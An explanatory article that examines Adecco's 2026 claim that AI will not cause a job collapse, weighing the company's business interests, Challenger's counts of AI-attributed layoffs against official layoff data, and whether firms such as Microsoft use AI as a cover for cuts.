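# Adecco Group's claim that AI will not cause an employment collapse

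## What Adecco said in July 2026 and what it stands to gain

The Adecco Group is a Swiss staffing company, the largest in the world. Employers pay it to find workers, mostly temporary ones. It also retrains people, advises companies on organising their staff and helps dismissed employees look for new work. On 23 July 2026 Adecco published a white paper on artificial intelligence and employment, and its chief executive, Denis Machuel, told Reuters that AI was bringing a "massive evolution" in work but that no "job apocalypse" was on the horizon.

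Machuel spoke during a run of layoffs that employers had linked to AI. John Revill of Reuters reported in *AI will not trigger employment collapse, staffing company Adecco Group says* that US employers had cited AI for nearly a quarter of their job cuts that year, and that Microsoft had just joined HSBC, Amazon and Standard Chartered in cutting staff while moving money into AI. Machuel said AI is "more about changing roles and tasks than eliminating jobs", and that some companies were using it as an excuse for cuts caused by weak performance, restructuring or other problems. He conceded that some entry-level jobs were disappearing.

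Machuel was making three claims, which need different kinds of evidence. The first is that employment has not collapsed, which labour statistics can test. The second is a forecast that it will not collapse, which he bases on the history of steam, electricity, information technology and the internet, and on the lack of any sign so far that AI will turn out differently. The third is that some companies blame AI for cuts with other causes, which is a claim about motives inside firms. If companies exaggerate AI's part in their layoffs, then layoff announcements are poor evidence of a coming collapse, but this does not show whether one will come.

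Adecco makes both its claim about the present and its forecast in the white paper and the interview, but it words the forecast more carefully in writing. In the press release on the white paper, Adecco Group's *AI is redesigning work* (2026), the company writes that AI is "likely" to follow the pattern of earlier technologies and "ultimately" to expand employment and raise real wages, which allows for some bad years before then. On the white paper's download page, Adecco Group's *On the threshold*, it writes that large-scale displacement "has yet to materialize". Machuel makes the accusation about AI as a cover in the interview, and it does not appear in the press release.

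### Tasks, jobs and the two rates

Much of the case depends on the difference between a task and a job. A task is one piece of work, such as checking an invoice, and a job is the set of tasks an employer pays one person to do. Software can take over a task without ending the job if enough other tasks remain or new ones arise.

*Beyond Job Displacement*, by the economists Autor and Thompson (2026), illustrates this with accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Forty years ago, both did a lot of "routine" work, meaning tasks with explicit rules that programmers can write into software. Both occupations seemed likely to become obsolete, but their outcomes differed. So counting the tasks a machine can do is an unreliable way to predict what will happen to the people who do them now.

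Some other terms come up constantly in this debate:

- An **AI-exposed occupation** is one in which AI could do or speed up a large share of the tasks, whether or not anyone uses it there.
- **Displacement** is the loss of work by people because a machine or program now does it.
- An **entry-level job** is a job meant for someone with little or no experience in the field.
- **AI washing** means naming AI as the reason for job cuts that a company made mainly for other reasons. It is the practice Machuel was describing to Reuters, though he did not use the phrase there.

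Adecco's headline evidence consists of two rates with different denominators:

employment rate = people of working age who have a job ÷ all people of working age × 100

unemployment rate = people without a job who are looking for one ÷ (people with a job + people without one who are looking) × 100

The second denominator is the labour force. Adecco gives an employment rate of 72.1% and an unemployment rate of 4.9% for the 38 mostly rich member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Out of every 1,000 people of working age, about 721 have a job, 37 are looking for one, and 242 are neither working nor looking, including students, carers, the early retired and people who have given up looking. If 30 of the 721 lost their jobs and did not look for new ones, the employment rate would fall by three points to 69.1%, but the unemployment rate would rise only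 from 4.9% to 5.1%.

### The white paper

Adecco commissioned *On the threshold* and developed it with Altermind, a small advisory firm with offices in Paris, Munich, London and Luxembourg. Altermind advises chief executives on strategy, mergers and policy. Part of its business is helping companies make their case, and it offers clients in the capital markets help with "strategic positioning" and "high-stakes communication". The white paper draws on existing academic research, institutional data and history, so readers who distrust Adecco or Altermind can check the original studies.

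In the press release Adecco gives these as the main arguments:

- Employment in the OECD countries is at a record high and unemployment is near its historic low, three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT.
- The share of US employment in AI-exposed jobs has stayed stable, according to an analysis from June 2026.
- Firms that adopt AI become more productive without replacing workers in the short term, as a study from the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, suggests.
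- AI changes tasks faster than it eliminates jobs.
- Few firms have built AI into their core work at scale.
- AI will probably go the way of earlier general-purpose technologies, meaning technologies such as steam or electricity that people use and improve across most of the economy.
- Entry-level and routine office work faces the greatest change, while the messiness of the physical world limits the effect on care, service work and skilled trades.
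- AI creates work of its own, including 1.9 million new AI-related jobs between 2022 and 2025.

Adecco presents slow adoption as an opportunity, since most companies have yet to reorganise. But the slower adoption has been, the weaker its first three arguments are as evidence about the next ten years. If most companies have hardly begun to use AI in earnest, one would expect stable employment figures whether or not AI turns out to be harmless.

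Adecco was also a little careless with its numbers. Near the top of the press release, it says 18% of US firms have integrated AI into core workflows at scale, but further down it puts what sounds like the same figure at fewer than one in ten. Its footnote for the 1.9 million new jobs cites an article with 1.3 million in the title. There may be good explanations, such as a different definition of adoption or a second category of jobs added to the first, but Adecco gives none in the release. Its main argument doesn't depend on either number.

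Going by the release, Adecco and Altermind are worried about "corporate inertia", meaning that companies are redesigning work too slowly to get value from what they have spent on AI. This differs from the worry most readers of layoff news have, and it leads directly to something Adecco sells.

### Hybrid workforce orchestration

Adecco calls the remedy "hybrid workforce orchestration". It means deciding which parts of an organisation's work should go to people, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), ordinary automation or robots, then managing the mixture and measuring whether it pays. Adecco presents this as a new management discipline that will define how work is organised for the next decade. Machuel called it "exactly our mission".

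Adecco also has a business advising top executives on where AI is most likely to work in their organisation and which other roles the people it displaces could fill. The business, r.Potential, is a joint venture that Adecco set up with the software company Salesforce. In *Is the Jobpocalypse Real?*, a podcast by the consultancy Bain, Machuel said that r.Potential came out of a "kill-the-company" workshop. He opened the workshop with the thought that AI might destroy Adecco, and that if so, Adecco should own the business that did it. In March 2026, when Adecco Group (2026) announced a wider agreement with Salesforce, Machuel said that the group was guiding its 100,000 clients through "strategic workforce reorganization".

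The white paper describes four scenarios for the labour market, ranging from a flourishing economy to one in which AI and robots replace workers at scale. Adecco calls all four "plausible" but considers the last the least consistent with current evidence. In all four, according to the press release, the "central opportunity" is to help organisations redesign and orchestrate work. Because this advice is the same whatever happens to employment, it cannot depend much on the evidence about employment, and that part of the white paper is best read as marketing.

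### What Adecco earns from

Adecco has three business units: Adecco itself for staffing, Akkodis for engineering and digital consulting, and LHH for career services and professional recruitment. Most of the group's revenue comes from flexible placement, according to Morningstar's *Adecco Group AG*. Clients pay Adecco for the hours a temporary worker works, and Adecco pays the worker and keeps the difference. In the third quarter of 2026, the gross margin was 18.9% of revenue. After Adecco's own running costs, its operating profit was 3.6% of revenue, before interest, tax, amortisation and one-off items. With margins this small, Adecco would suffer badly if its clients needed far fewer people, so it has an obvious reason to hope that they won't, and to tell investors so.

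But Adecco also makes money from layoffs. Through LHH it sells "career transition", a service in which employers pay LHH to help the people they dismiss find new jobs. In the autumn of 2023, Adecco Group's *AD HOC ANNOUNCEMENT pursuant to Art. 53 Listing Rules* (2023) reported that LHH's career transition revenue had grown 84% over a year. Two years later, Adecco Group (2025) said the same service had helped LHH return to growth. Machuel's accusation that companies use AI as a cover is based partly on what dismissed people tell LHH when it asks why they lost their jobs.

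Retraining and advice on reorganisation, by contrast, sell best when work is changing a lot, whatever happens to the number of jobs. Across all its business lines, Adecco would gain most if AI disrupted nearly every company, employers constantly needed to retrain, move and replace people, and total employment held up. The white paper describes more or less that outcome. The Next Web's *Adecco's CEO says AI is changing jobs, not destroying them* makes the simpler point that Adecco "sells human labour for a living" while relying heavily on the technology it is playing down.

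The claim could be true even though Adecco stands to gain from it. A staffing company sees orders for workers week by week, so it might notice a fall in demand before it appears in official statistics. But when Machuel goes beyond what Adecco can observe and predicts what will happen, his stake in the answer is a reason to look for evidence elsewhere.

AI could hurt a staffing company by reducing the number of people its clients need, or by letting clients find workers with software instead of an agency, even if they need just as many. Machuel could therefore be right about employment and Adecco could still be in trouble. The company's shares fell sharply in November 2025 over investors' questions about its AI plans and its dividend, The Next Web reported. A year later they were 47% below their level of five years earlier, according to Corriere del Ticino's *L'intelligenza artificiale non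 sta provocando un calo della domanda di personale* (2026). Fear of AI can't explain all of that fall, because ChatGPT only appeared about a year into the period.

### The agents in Adecco's own offices

Adecco is a test case for its own argument, since recruiting is office work with a lot of routine. In Netzwoche's *Adecco-CEO* (2026), an interview from October, Machuel put recruiting at 60 to 70% of the group's business. He said the company went through the recruiting process with its recruiters and decided whether a person or an AI should do each step. Recruiters no longer have to make hundreds of calls to ask the same simple questions. The AI agents began with text and can now also speak, and candidates may refuse to deal with them.

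Adecco (2026) reported that by June 2026 the agents had held 1.2 million exchanges with candidates in ten countries, including 250,000 completed interviews for 50,000 jobs. The agents worked at seven stages of recruitment, from pre-screening to onboarding, and just over half of the exchanges took place outside normal working hours. The company also said it had halved the time it needed to supply a worker in its leading markets.

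By November, the agents were in use in 19 countries, and Corriere del Ticino reported that more than 80% of Adecco's revenue had AI support, against a goal of 70% for the year. Machuel told Bain that Adecco calculates this share by adding up the revenue from every process in which agents take part. The percentages therefore measure how widely Adecco has spread the agents, not how much of the work they do.

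The time saved, which Adecco put at 15% in the United Kingdom, is a better guide to that. If the same saving held for all of the group's approximately 27,000 recruiters, it would free as many hours as roughly 4,000 full-time recruiters work. Adecco would then need fewer recruiters unless it found enough extra business to fill those hours.

Machuel expects the extra business. He told Netzwoche that he did not foresee a smaller workforce, and he explained on the Bain podcast that the staffing market is fragmented, so a more efficient Adecco can win a larger share of it and "do more with the same number of people". This plan is sensible for one company but does not work for the whole industry. If Adecco takes clients from its competitors without hiring more recruiters, the competitors' recruiters have less to do, and some may lose their jobs even at companies that never installed an AI agent.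 Adecco's headcount could stay level for years while the number of recruiters worldwide fell. For the same reason, steady headcount at any company that grows by taking sales from rivals does not prove that AI is harmless.

### What rivals and others were arguing

Kelly, another staffing company, made a similar argument in KellyOCG's *Thanks to AI, employers are rethinking tasks, not just job definitions* (2026). It said that most roles would survive, though their tasks would change quickly, and that "only" 10 to 15% of jobs were vulnerable to replacement within five years. Even 10% is a large share. In the example of 1,000 people above, it is 72 jobs. If all 72 people lost their work, kept looking and found nothing, the unemployment rate would rise from 4.9% to about 14%. Kelly does not predict this, and vulnerable jobs may survive or give way to new ones. But Kelly's reassurance depends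 almost entirely on those new jobs appearing.

Randstad, another large competitor, stressed training. Randstad USA's *labour market outlook 2026* reported that 78% of workers were ready to adopt AI but 46% doubted that their employer would invest in teaching them. Like Adecco, Randstad describes AI as a skills problem, which staffing companies can offer to solve.

The claim that jobs change faster than they vanish has support from outside the industry. The European Training Foundation, an agency of the European Union, reached much the same view in *AI and the job market*, which finds that job transformation outweighs job loss. Its position is more guarded than Machuel's, because it describes the effects as uneven and dependent on policy and rejects the idea of automatic progress as well as that of mass job destruction.

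### Before and after July

Machuel already held this view before July. On the Bain podcast, he called the job apocalypse "an absolute nonsense" and argued that every general-purpose technology had, over time, created at least as many jobs as it destroyed. He also said that talk about AI and general uncertainty about the world had, to some extent, made employers slower to recruit permanent staff, while demand for flexible workers was growing strongly. He took that demand as a sign of a solid economy. It may be, but employers also have good reason to hire temps when they do not know how many people they will need in two years.

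Adecco's surveys of executives go back at least to late 2023, when Oxford Economics asked 2,000 executives in nine countries what AI meant for their talent strategy, for its report *Leading through the great disruption* (2024). A more recent survey, reported in Adecco Group's *Global study finds widening gap between AI ambition and workforce readiness*, fits poorly with the white paper's cheerful tone. Only 36% of business leaders said their talent strategy clearly showed that AI would create opportunities for employees. The other 64% don't necessarily expect job losses, but if AI creates as much work as Adecco expects, most of its clients have yet to plan for it.

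The company repeated its claim on 12 November 2026 with its third-quarter results, and the results were good. EconoTimes' *Adecco Group Net Income Rises 27%* (2026) gives the details:

| Third quarter of 2026 | Result | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Group revenue | €5.998 billion | +3.7% (organic) |
| Operating profit (EBITA, without one-off items) | €213 million | +10% (organic) |
| Net income | €113 million | +27% |
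| Adecco unit, revenue | | +4.7% |
| Adecco unit in France, revenue | | −4% |
| Akkodis, revenue | | flat |
| LHH, revenue | | +1% |

"Organic" growth excludes the effects of exchange rates and of companies bought or sold. Permanent placement, which Machuel thought talk about AI had slowed, returned to growth. trend.at's *Adecco* (2026) reported that the shares rose by almost 16% at their peak that day. Adecco also announced a further €75 million in yearly savings and a new structure from January 2027, saying it wanted a simpler organisation.

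These figures are evidence against a collapse in demand for workers, at least among Adecco's clients and up to September. They are weaker evidence that demand is strong. Growth had been faster in the first quarter, when Adecco Group (2026) reported 5.3% and said it had outgrown its main competitors by 3.65 percentage points. That implies the competitors grew by about 1.7%. A good part of Adecco's growth that quarter came from taking business from other staffing companies, which doesn't show much about how many workers employers want.

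Machuel's wording was milder in November than in July. In remarks that Corriere del Ticino carried, he said AI was not *yet* producing general structural changes in the labour market and that, despite some caution in hiring, demand for staff had not so far fallen overall. He added that some companies had sharply cut their hiring of first-time workers, and that several had since begun to correct their plans because they feared running short of new talent.

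## How job cuts are counted as caused by AI

When Machuel spoke to Reuters in July, he was arguing against a figure showing that US employers had cited AI for nearly a quarter of their job cuts that year. The figure comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that reports monthly on layoff plans. According to its latest report at the time, the *June 2026 Challenger Report* (2026), employers announced 443,604 job cuts in the first half of the year and cited AI for 101,743 of them, or 23%.

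An **announced job cut** is a job that an employer says it will eliminate, whether or not anyone is later dismissed. An **AI-attributed cut** is an announced job cut for which the employer names AI as the reason. The 23% is therefore the share of announced job cuts that employers attributed to AI.

Challenger writes that employers cited AI in 101,743 "job cut announcements". This figure counts jobs rather than separate announcements, and far fewer companies were involved. Axios' *October layoffs hit 22-year high as labor market wobbles, Challenger says* (2025) reports that nearly 450 companies announced layoffs in October 2025, the most in any month that year. They planned to cut 153,074 jobs, an average of about 340 each.

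### From a layoff notice to a reason

Challenger first collects layoff plans. CME Group (2026), an exchange operator, describes Challenger's report as a count of corporate layoff announcements based on mass-layoff data from state labour departments. The states have this data because of the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act. According to LayoffAlert's *WARN Act Database*, the act requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or a mass layoff of 50 or more workers. Challenger evidently also uses companies' public statements, since its November report discusses a plan that runs to 2030, which a 60-day notice would not cover.

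The firm then records each cut by month, industry, state and reason. The month is when the cut was announced. The state is where the layoff takes place or where the company has its headquarters, depending on the information in the announcement.

Challenger used 24 reasons for job cuts in the first half of 2026, from AI down to avian flu (87 cuts) and natural disaster (36). The counts add up to 443,604, the total for all cuts, so each job is counted under only one reason. Challenger could perhaps split a company's planned cuts between reasons, but it has no category for "partly AI". It listed only 1,837 cuts, fewer than one in 200, under "no reason provided".

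AI became a listed reason for job cuts in 2023, so earlier figures cannot show how many cuts employers would have attributed to AI or to similar software under another name.

Several of the older headings cover much the same ground:

| Reason given | Cuts, first half of 2026 | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 101,743 | 22.9% |
| Restructuring | 54,661 | 12.3% |
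| Cost-cutting | 34,218 | 7.7% |
| Technological update (automation) | 1,353 | 0.3% |

The headings have different definitions, but a single round of job cuts can fit several of them. "Technological update" covers other kinds of automation, "restructuring" covers a change in how the company is organised, and "cost-cutting" covers a wish to spend less. Suppose an insurer buys an AI system for handling claims, merges two departments and cuts 500 jobs to save money. All four headings fit, and the choice depends largely on how the company words its announcement. An employer that would once have said "automation" can now say "AI", and many probably do, given how small the last row of the table is.

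If half of the AI-attributed cuts were ordinary restructuring, AI's share would fall from 23% to about 11%. If AI was the real reason for half of the cuts listed under restructuring and cost-cutting, its share would rise to about 33%. Both cases are hypothetical, but they show that AI's share could change substantially even if the number of jobs cut stayed the same. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) makes the related point that when a company announces AI projects without saying which work will change, its plan looks much like plain cost-cutting.

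### A series that jumps about

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) lists 54,836 AI-attributed job cuts for 2025, or 4.5% of the 1,206,374 cuts announced that year. AI-attributed cuts from 2023 through 2025 totaled 71,825, so 2023 and 2024 together accounted for about 17,000. In 2026, AI-attributed cuts had reached 142,393 by the end of November, or 21% of the 692,510 announced.

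The number of job cuts attributed to AI has risen a great deal, but unevenly. More than half of the 2025 total came in October, for which Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *October Challenger Report* (2025) gives 31,039. There were 142 in December.

The table below shows monthly figures for 2026. The July row is the difference between two consecutive published running totals, and entries marked "about" are estimates from published totals, percentages and ratios.

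| 2026 | All announced cuts | AI-attributed cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 108,435 | about 7,600 | 7% |
| February | 48,307 | about 4,900 | about 10% |
| March | 60,620 | about 15,200 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August and September | 96,162 | about 7,400 | about 8% |
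| October | 43,994 | about 1,300 | about 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

The share of job cuts attributed to AI varies widely from month to month, so a few months' figures are a poor guide to later ones. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for May counted 38,579 cuts attributed to AI, the highest monthly total since the firm began tracking AI as a reason. Five months later, AI accounted for about 3% of announced cuts. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, then reported that AI-attributed cuts rose more than sixteenfold in a single month.

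A few large employers can dominate a month's count of job cuts attributed to AI, so the sixteenfold rise between October and November does not mean that AI became that much better at office work. In *Challenger Report*, the firm's own account of November, Blumenfeld (2026) reports that consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts, their highest monthly total since at least 2012. Ohio had 15,790 cuts, up from 1,380 in November 2025. Procter & Gamble, a consumer products company based in Ohio, said it would reduce the workforce that makes and ships its goods by 20 to 30% by 2030. Its plan very probably accounts for most of the cuts in both figures.

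If Challenger attributed that plan to AI, as the firm's comments suggest, one company could have supplied more than half of November's AI-attributed cuts. In *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Inland News Today's reprint of a report from The Hill, Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that consumer products makers and insurers were now citing AI, "not just technology companies". This could be an important change, because technology companies had announced nearly a third of all cuts in the first half of the year, but a single month is weak evidence for it.

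Totals over several months are more reliable than the figure for any one month, and they support the claim that employers cite AI much more often than they did in 2025.

### Taking the federal government out

Job cuts attributed to AI were rising while total cuts for all reasons were falling. Employers announced 40% fewer cuts overall in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025. Someone could cite this decline to argue that AI is doing no great harm.

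They would be wrong to, because most of the fall happened in Washington. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's project for shrinking the federal government, was cutting staff and contracts on a huge scale. Government cuts then fell from 288,628 in the first half of 2025 to 17,790 a year later. Without them the comparison is:

First half of 2025: 744,308 − 288,628 = 455,680

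First half of 2026: 443,604 − 17,790 = 425,814

Change: (425,814 − 455,680) ÷ 455,680 ≈ −7%

So employers outside government announced nearly as many cuts as the year before. Challenger avoids the same distortion by comparing 2026 with 2024. Employers announced 397,755 cuts through May 2026, up from 385,859 in the same months of 2024.

The federal cuts also lowered AI's share of job cuts in 2025. Without the 293,753 cuts that Challenger attributed directly to DOGE, that share would have been 6% instead of 4.5%. This is still far below the 23% of early 2026, so the federal cuts explain little of the rise.

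Outside October, employers attributed 23,797 job cuts to AI in 2025, so the first half of that year had at most that many. At least 431,883 cuts outside government in that half were therefore for other reasons. In the first half of 2026 there were about 324,000 such cuts, assuming that few government bodies cited AI. So from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, AI-attributed cuts rose by at least 78,000, while cuts outside government for other reasons fell by at least 108,000.

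One would expect this pattern if employers had started attributing cuts to AI that they would have made anyway, or if AI really was eliminating jobs at technology companies in a year when other industries had less trouble. The industry figures give some support to the second explanation. Retailers alone announced 67,000 fewer cuts than the year before, while technology companies announced 63,000 more. Relabeling would not explain why cuts fell in retail and rose in technology. It could still account for some of the rise within technology, but Challenger's totals don't show how much.

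### AI-attributed cuts beside all layoffs

"A quarter of job cuts" is easily misread as a quarter of the people who lose their jobs. Measuring the size of that error requires the total number of people who lose their jobs.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates layoffs and discharges every month in its Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS). The survey covers the whole economy outside farming and breaks its results down by industry and size of workplace (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Job Openings and Labor Turnover*, 2025). Its "layoffs and discharges" category includes nearly everyone whose employer ended the job, including people fired for misconduct and seasonal workers whose season is over. The figure was 1.567 million in the latest survey, for October 2026 (Carter, *Job Market*, 2026).

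*Layoffs and Discharges* (2026), from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts the US total for 2025 at 21.169 million. Challenger counted 1.206 million announced job cuts that year, less than 6% of that total, because most American layoffs are too small or too ordinary to be announced.

Here are the AI-attributed cuts as a share of all layoffs and discharges:

| Period | AI-attributed cuts | All layoffs and discharges | Share |
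|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 54,836 | 21,169,000 | 0.3% |
| May 2026 (highest month) | 38,579 | 1,761,000 | 2.2% |
| October 2026 (latest survey) | about 1,300 | 1,567,000 | 0.1% |
| April to October 2026 | about 93,800 | 11,907,000 | 0.8% |

October is a favorable month to pick, so the last row, which covers seven months, is the fairest guide to 2026. In that period, employers announced about one AI-attributed cut for every 127 layoffs and discharges. "Nearly a quarter" and "less than one in a hundred" are both correct and differ only in their denominator.

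The 0.8% is not an estimate of how many layoffs AI causes, because the government's survey does not ask employers why they let people go. AI may have played a part in some of the millions of layoffs that no company announced. It probably played a smaller part in those than in the announced ones, since restaurants and building firms lay off a lot of people and technology companies dominate Challenger's list, but this is a guess. The two counts also differ in timing, since Challenger counts a job when the employer announces the cut and the Bureau counts it when the worker leaves.

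The official numbers are too coarse to confirm or refute Challenger's. When the Bureau first published its August 2026 estimate, FRED showed 1.641 million layoffs and discharges. A month later, it showed 1.768 million for August. The revision of 127,000 was more than three times the number of AI-attributed cuts in May, the record month. Even if employers had carried out all of May's cuts at once, the survey's ordinary noise could have hidden them.

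The survey can rule out a wave of layoffs large enough to matter nationally. There were 324,000 fewer layoffs and discharges in October 2026 than a year earlier. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, put the layoff rate at 1%, near historic lows.

The information sector, which includes software, telecoms and media companies, moved the other way, with layoffs and discharges rising by 25,000 in October, according to webindia123's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (2026). Employers attributed almost no new cuts to AI that month. Some of these layoffs may have been part of plans that technology companies announced in the spring, but a one-month rise in one sector could also be noise.

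### Jobs that disappear without an announcement

Challenger can count only announced cuts, and a company can shrink without announcing any. If a company has 1,000 clerks, a tenth of whom quit or retire each year, and it stops replacing them, it will have 900 after one year, 810 after two and 729 after three. It will have cut its clerical staff by 27% without dismissing anybody, and will have had nothing to report to Challenger or to a state labour department. Americans quit 3.3 million jobs in October 2026, about twice as many as they lost through layoffs and discharges, so employers have plenty of chances to cut staff this way. If AI reduces employment mainly by leading companies to hire fewer people, most of its effect will not appear in the Challenger reports.

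Small companies are also mostly missing from these counts. The WARN Act does not apply to a firm with 60 employees, and such a firm seldom issues a press release when it lays off four bookkeepers.

The Challenger reports also cover only US-based employers. Of the companies that Reuters named in July, Amazon and Microsoft belong in the count, but it would leave out most of the cuts at HSBC and Standard Chartered, which have their headquarters in London. Adecco makes its claim about the OECD countries as a whole, and the Challenger figures provide no evidence for most of them.

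### Cuts that may never happen, or have several causes

Other features of the count also raise it. Challenger counts all the cuts in a plan in the month the plan is announced, and CME Group advises caution with the report because it does not separate layoffs due soon from those due later. Challenger added Procter & Gamble's planned cuts to its total in November 2026, although the last of those jobs will go in 2030 if the company carries out its plan. The Hill nevertheless reported that employers "shed" jobs in November when describing the 75,321 job cuts announced that month.

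*What we do*, a methods page from a website that tracks WARN notices, says employers later withdraw some notices and amend others, so the number of workers who leave may be higher or lower than first announced. Some people in Challenger's totals also take early retirement or another offer to leave, rather than being sacked.

The hardest problem is defining "because of AI". In the June report, Andy Challenger described technology companies as restructuring around AI, automating roles and moving budgets towards new capabilities. Of these, only automating roles is displacement. A company that dismisses 1,000 salespeople to pay for data centres has cut jobs because of AI in one sense, but AI is not doing their work. In a comment that CME Group carried in April, Challenger said that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles" was being replaced.

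The distinction matters for predicting whether the jobs will return. If AI can do the work, employers have no reason to hire people for it again. If a company cut jobs only to free up money for AI, it may need to rehire when that spending slows or the unfinished work piles up.

### Challenger's own interest and its own caution

Challenger sells outplacement services for dismissed employees, as Adecco does through LHH. Its widely quoted monthly report on layoffs is good advertising, and the May report ends with an offer of these services. A large AI figure attracts publicity, so some suspicion is reasonable.

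Suspicion of Challenger's motives should not go too far, because the firm publishes comparisons that one simply trying to frighten people would leave out. Its quarterly totals go back to 1989 and show the recessions where one would expect them. It prints the 226,242 cuts that employers announced in the second quarter of 2026 alongside the 1,238,364 announced in the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic struck.

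Challenger, Gray & Christmas does not claim that AI is wrecking the labour market. In its May report, which had the record AI figure, Andy Challenger said that AI "isn't yet the jobpocalypse some predicted" and compared it with spreadsheets and email. He and Machuel agree on that point. He also accurately called AI the leading reason "companies give", but the firm's December 2025 report said AI was "responsible for" 54,836 announced layoffs, as if the cause were known. Human Resources Director, a trade publication, notes that the count reflects the reasons employers give and does not independently measure what drove each cut.

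### Asking employers on an official form

A government could try to improve on this by requiring employers to answer, as New York State did in March 2025. Its labour department added a question to the form that employers file before a mass layoff, asking whether the layoff is due to "technological innovation or automation". An employer that answers yes must then name the technology, such as AI or robots.

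Nearly a year later no employer had answered yes, even though some of the large companies filing notices had talked publicly about doing more with AI and fewer people. Perhaps these companies tell investors one thing and a regulator another, which bears on Machuel's charge that AI serves as a cover. Another explanation is that "due to" is a strong phrase, so a company that is cutting staff to pay for AI, or because it expects AI to save work next year, can honestly leave the box empty. Both New York's count and Challenger's depend on what an employer is willing to call a cause, so New York's zero is probably too low and Challenger's figure may be too high.

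US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter on the jobs they had cut because of AI. It was still a proposal in early 2026. The bill usefully goes further than New York's form by also requiring employers to report the people they had hired or retrained because of AI and the vacancies they had decided not to fill because of it. Challenger has no way to count those unfilled vacancies. But employers would still decide which vacancies to attribute to AI.

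## Whether companies use AI as a cover for job cuts

Machuel accused only some companies of using AI as a cover for job cuts, according to Revill. This is almost certainly true, since two or three such companies would be enough. It matters to the wider argument only if the practice is common enough to make the layoff counts misleading. The counts can't show how common it is, because they rely on the reasons employers give. Finding out requires looking at individual companies to see how each was doing at the time, whether it had hired too many people before, and what happened to the work of the people it laid off.

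### Four ways AI can be behind a cut

| Kind of cut | What the company did | Is it AI washing? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Dismissed people whose work software already does | No |
| Anticipation | Dismissed people because managers expect software to do the work soon | Only on a broad definition |
| Funding | Cut payroll to pay for AI | Disputed |
| Pretext | Named AI, although AI played little part | Yes |

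A single round of layoffs can mix all four.

Layoffs made in anticipation of AI savings are hard to classify because the market research firm Forrester uses "AI-washing" both for vague references to AI and for layoffs that come too early, before the savings exist, as Zillman reported in *‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’* (2026). If the term covers only false reasons, it excludes a manager who sincerely expects too much of AI and so makes a bad forecast. Such forecasts seem to be common. Lichtenberg reported in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (2026) that Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, advised people to read past the headlines. Cappelli said "They're just hoping" about companies, which actually write that they *expect* AI to cover the work.

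Job cuts that fund AI investment are disputed for a different reason. In March 2026 the software company Atlassian said that cutting 1,600 roles would "self-fund further investment in AI", according to a Financial Times analysis that The Irish Times reprinted. AI is a real reason for that cut and Atlassian stated it openly, so it is hard to call this a cover. But people who hear that Atlassian cut 1,600 jobs because of AI will mostly assume that software now does the work.

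Because money is interchangeable, a company that spends heavily on AI can also describe any saving as a contribution to it, including the closure of a product that was already failing. In January 2026, Meta cut 1,000 jobs from its metaverse division, which builds virtual worlds, and moved the money to AI devices. Probably only Meta's managers could say whether it would have kept the division if it had had no AI devices to build. It seems fair to call a job cut linked to AI spending "AI washing" if the company would have made it anyway, or if the company lets people believe that software is taking over the work.

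### Microsoft and Amazon

Two of the four companies that Reuters named in July had denied that AI was replacing the people they dismissed.

Microsoft announced on 6 July 2026 that it was cutting about 4,800 roles, or 2.1% of its workforce. Coleman, the chief people officer, wrote in her staff memo, *The latest in our company transformation*, that these roles "are not being replaced by AI", although AI could now automate some everyday tasks. Most of the cuts fell on the commercial business and on Xbox, the games division. Xbox lost 1,600 jobs immediately and would lose another 1,600 by the end of the 2027 financial year, according to ABC News' *Microsoft is laying off 4,800 workers* (2026).

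A third of Microsoft's 4,800 job cuts were at Xbox, which had ordinary business problems that the company admitted. Xbox's new head, Asha Sharma, said that the business was "not healthy" and that its profit margin had dropped to 3%. The Straits Times' *Microsoft AI layoffs* (2026) reported that, excluding the games publisher Activision Blizzard King, Microsoft had put more than $20 billion into games over five years while yearly revenue fell by nearly half a billion dollars.

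The other two thirds may be partly funding. Microsoft's shares had lost nearly 23% in six months, and in April it had alarmed investors by projecting $190 billion of spending for 2026. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said Microsoft had been shrinking its workforce "in order to pay for its AI investments". Taken literally, this can't be right. If each job cost Microsoft $300,000 a year, which is only an assumption:

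4,800 × $300,000 = $1.44 billion

That is less than 1% of $190 billion, or about three days of the planned spending. Luria's fuller point was that a lower headcount had let Microsoft grow faster while keeping its margins, and this is much more plausible. Investors who are nervous about data centre bills may want to see the company cut costs elsewhere, even if the savings cover little of the spending.

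Microsoft also often cuts jobs around the end of its financial year in June, and it had eliminated more than 15,000 positions in 2025 amid record profits, according to Fortune (2025). Xinhua's *Microsoft to cut about 4,800 jobs globally* (2026) reports that the company had about 228,000 employees in June 2025. The 4,800 figure excludes employees who took voluntary retirement. Microsoft had offered this to about 9,000 Americans, and more than 30% accepted, so at least about 2,700 left that way. The figure also excludes the more than 4,000 employees Microsoft had moved into new roles over the year.

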